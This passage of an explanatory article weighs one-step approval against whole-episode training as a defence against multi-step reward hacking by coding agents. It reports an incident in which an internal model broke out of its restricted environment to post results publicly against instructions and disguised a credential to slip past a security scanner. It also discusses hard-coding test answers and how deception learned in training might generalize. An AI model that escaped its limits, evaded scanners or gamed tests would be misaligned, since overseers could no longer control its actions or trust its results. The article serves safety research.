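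| Training | Short tasks | Long tasks, if only opportunity matters | Long tasks, if the horizon matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Whole episode | 2% | 10% | 25% |

The training tests would need real weaknesses, because with graders as strong as those in SWE-Marathon, cheating would rarely be rewarded and neither kind of training would teach it. The researchers would also need an untrained copy to measure how much the model cheated before training. They would have to compare copies of similar ability, because an agent that can't do the job honestly has more reason to cheat. If the horizon matters, the difference between the two kinds of training should be largest for exploits that take several steps to earn any reward.

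### A paused model and an argument about goals

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model used inside the company. The model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly, as the benchmark's instructions directed. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop it. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

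OpenAI doesn't say how long the model's training episodes were, so its account can't show that long-horizon training caused the behavior. Forgetting may have contributed, since better memory for instructions helped. OpenAI points out that each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. An overseer using one-step approval could also miss this, because they score actions one at a time. One-step training removes the reward for coordinating such a sequence, but developers would still need to monitor whole runs.

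Shah estimated training lengths as part of an argument about which goals models learn. If training rewards deception over a week, he expects a model to learn to pursue whatever raises its score within that week. Taking over the world would require a much more ambitious goal with a far longer horizon, and he sees no reason to expect a model to learn one by default. He adds that deception learned on short tasks might still generalize to long ones, and that nobody has an argument ruling this out.

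The OpenAI incidents fit Shah's prediction, since in both the model was apparently trying to finish the task in front of it. The tool-choosing experiment also fits, because models trained on immediate rewards became short-sighted, although the models were small and the task was simple. But his argument gives little reason to worry less about reward hacking. A SWE-Marathon run lasts at most 10 hours, so a week-long training episode could reward every exploit found there. The argument also depends on episodes staying short. Shah seems to have recorded the interview around the end of 2025, since he describes a paper from that December as just released, and companies may have lengthened their training episodes since then.

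### What one-step training would cost

The best evidence on step-level training for coding agents comes from Cui and colleagues, who added scores for individual steps to the usual reward for passing the final tests. A step earns credit if the agent opens a file relevant to the problem or makes a failing test pass, and loses credit if it breaks something that worked. A step also receives part of the credit for later improvements, 18% of the value of an improvement one step later and 7% of one ten steps later.

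The table shows the percentage of real software problems that the agents solved on two benchmarks:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 |
| Final reward only | 59.4 | 34.7 |
| Final reward and step scores, none passed back | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| Final reward and step scores, some passed back | 63.8 | 39.3 |

Passing step credit back to earlier steps added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 1.0 on the other, so training provided most of its benefit without it. But every trained agent received the final reward for the whole episode, so the results don't show how much performance would drop with a one-step horizon, where an agent is trained on step scores alone. These agents also scored well below the leading models, one of which reached 96% on the first benchmark.

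The researchers had advantages in scoring steps that an ordinary overseer lacks. Their data identified the files that mattered, often from a known solution, and they could run the final tests after every change. In open-ended work, someone would have to judge whether opening a file was sensible. If the tests are weak, an edit that hard-codes the answers raises the step score immediately, so an agent trained one step at a time would learn to make it.

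Shah, a MONA researcher, concedes that one-step approval rules out some brilliant plans along with the hacks, but he guesses it might improve performance for current models. This is because an overseer can praise good tests and criticize a poor choice of software library in the same attempt, which teaches the model more than a single score for the result. He calls this speculation and says the approach would need much more human input.

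If a person spent one minute judging each of the 455,362 turns in Cui and colleagues' training run, the work would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years full-time. Judging only the 9,600 finished attempts, at a minute each, would take 160 hours. A language model could do the judging far more cheaply, but its mistakes would become part of the score.

None of the three coding-agent methods described here uses one-step approval. Shah said companies could "plausibly" adopt it for their leading models if multi-step reward hacking becomes a big enough problem. Developers could reduce the judging time by judging larger steps. With five stages per attempt instead of 47 turns, the same training run would need 800 hours of judging. Each stage would then last about nine turns, and an exploit completed within one stage would be rewarded just as it is under whole-episode training.
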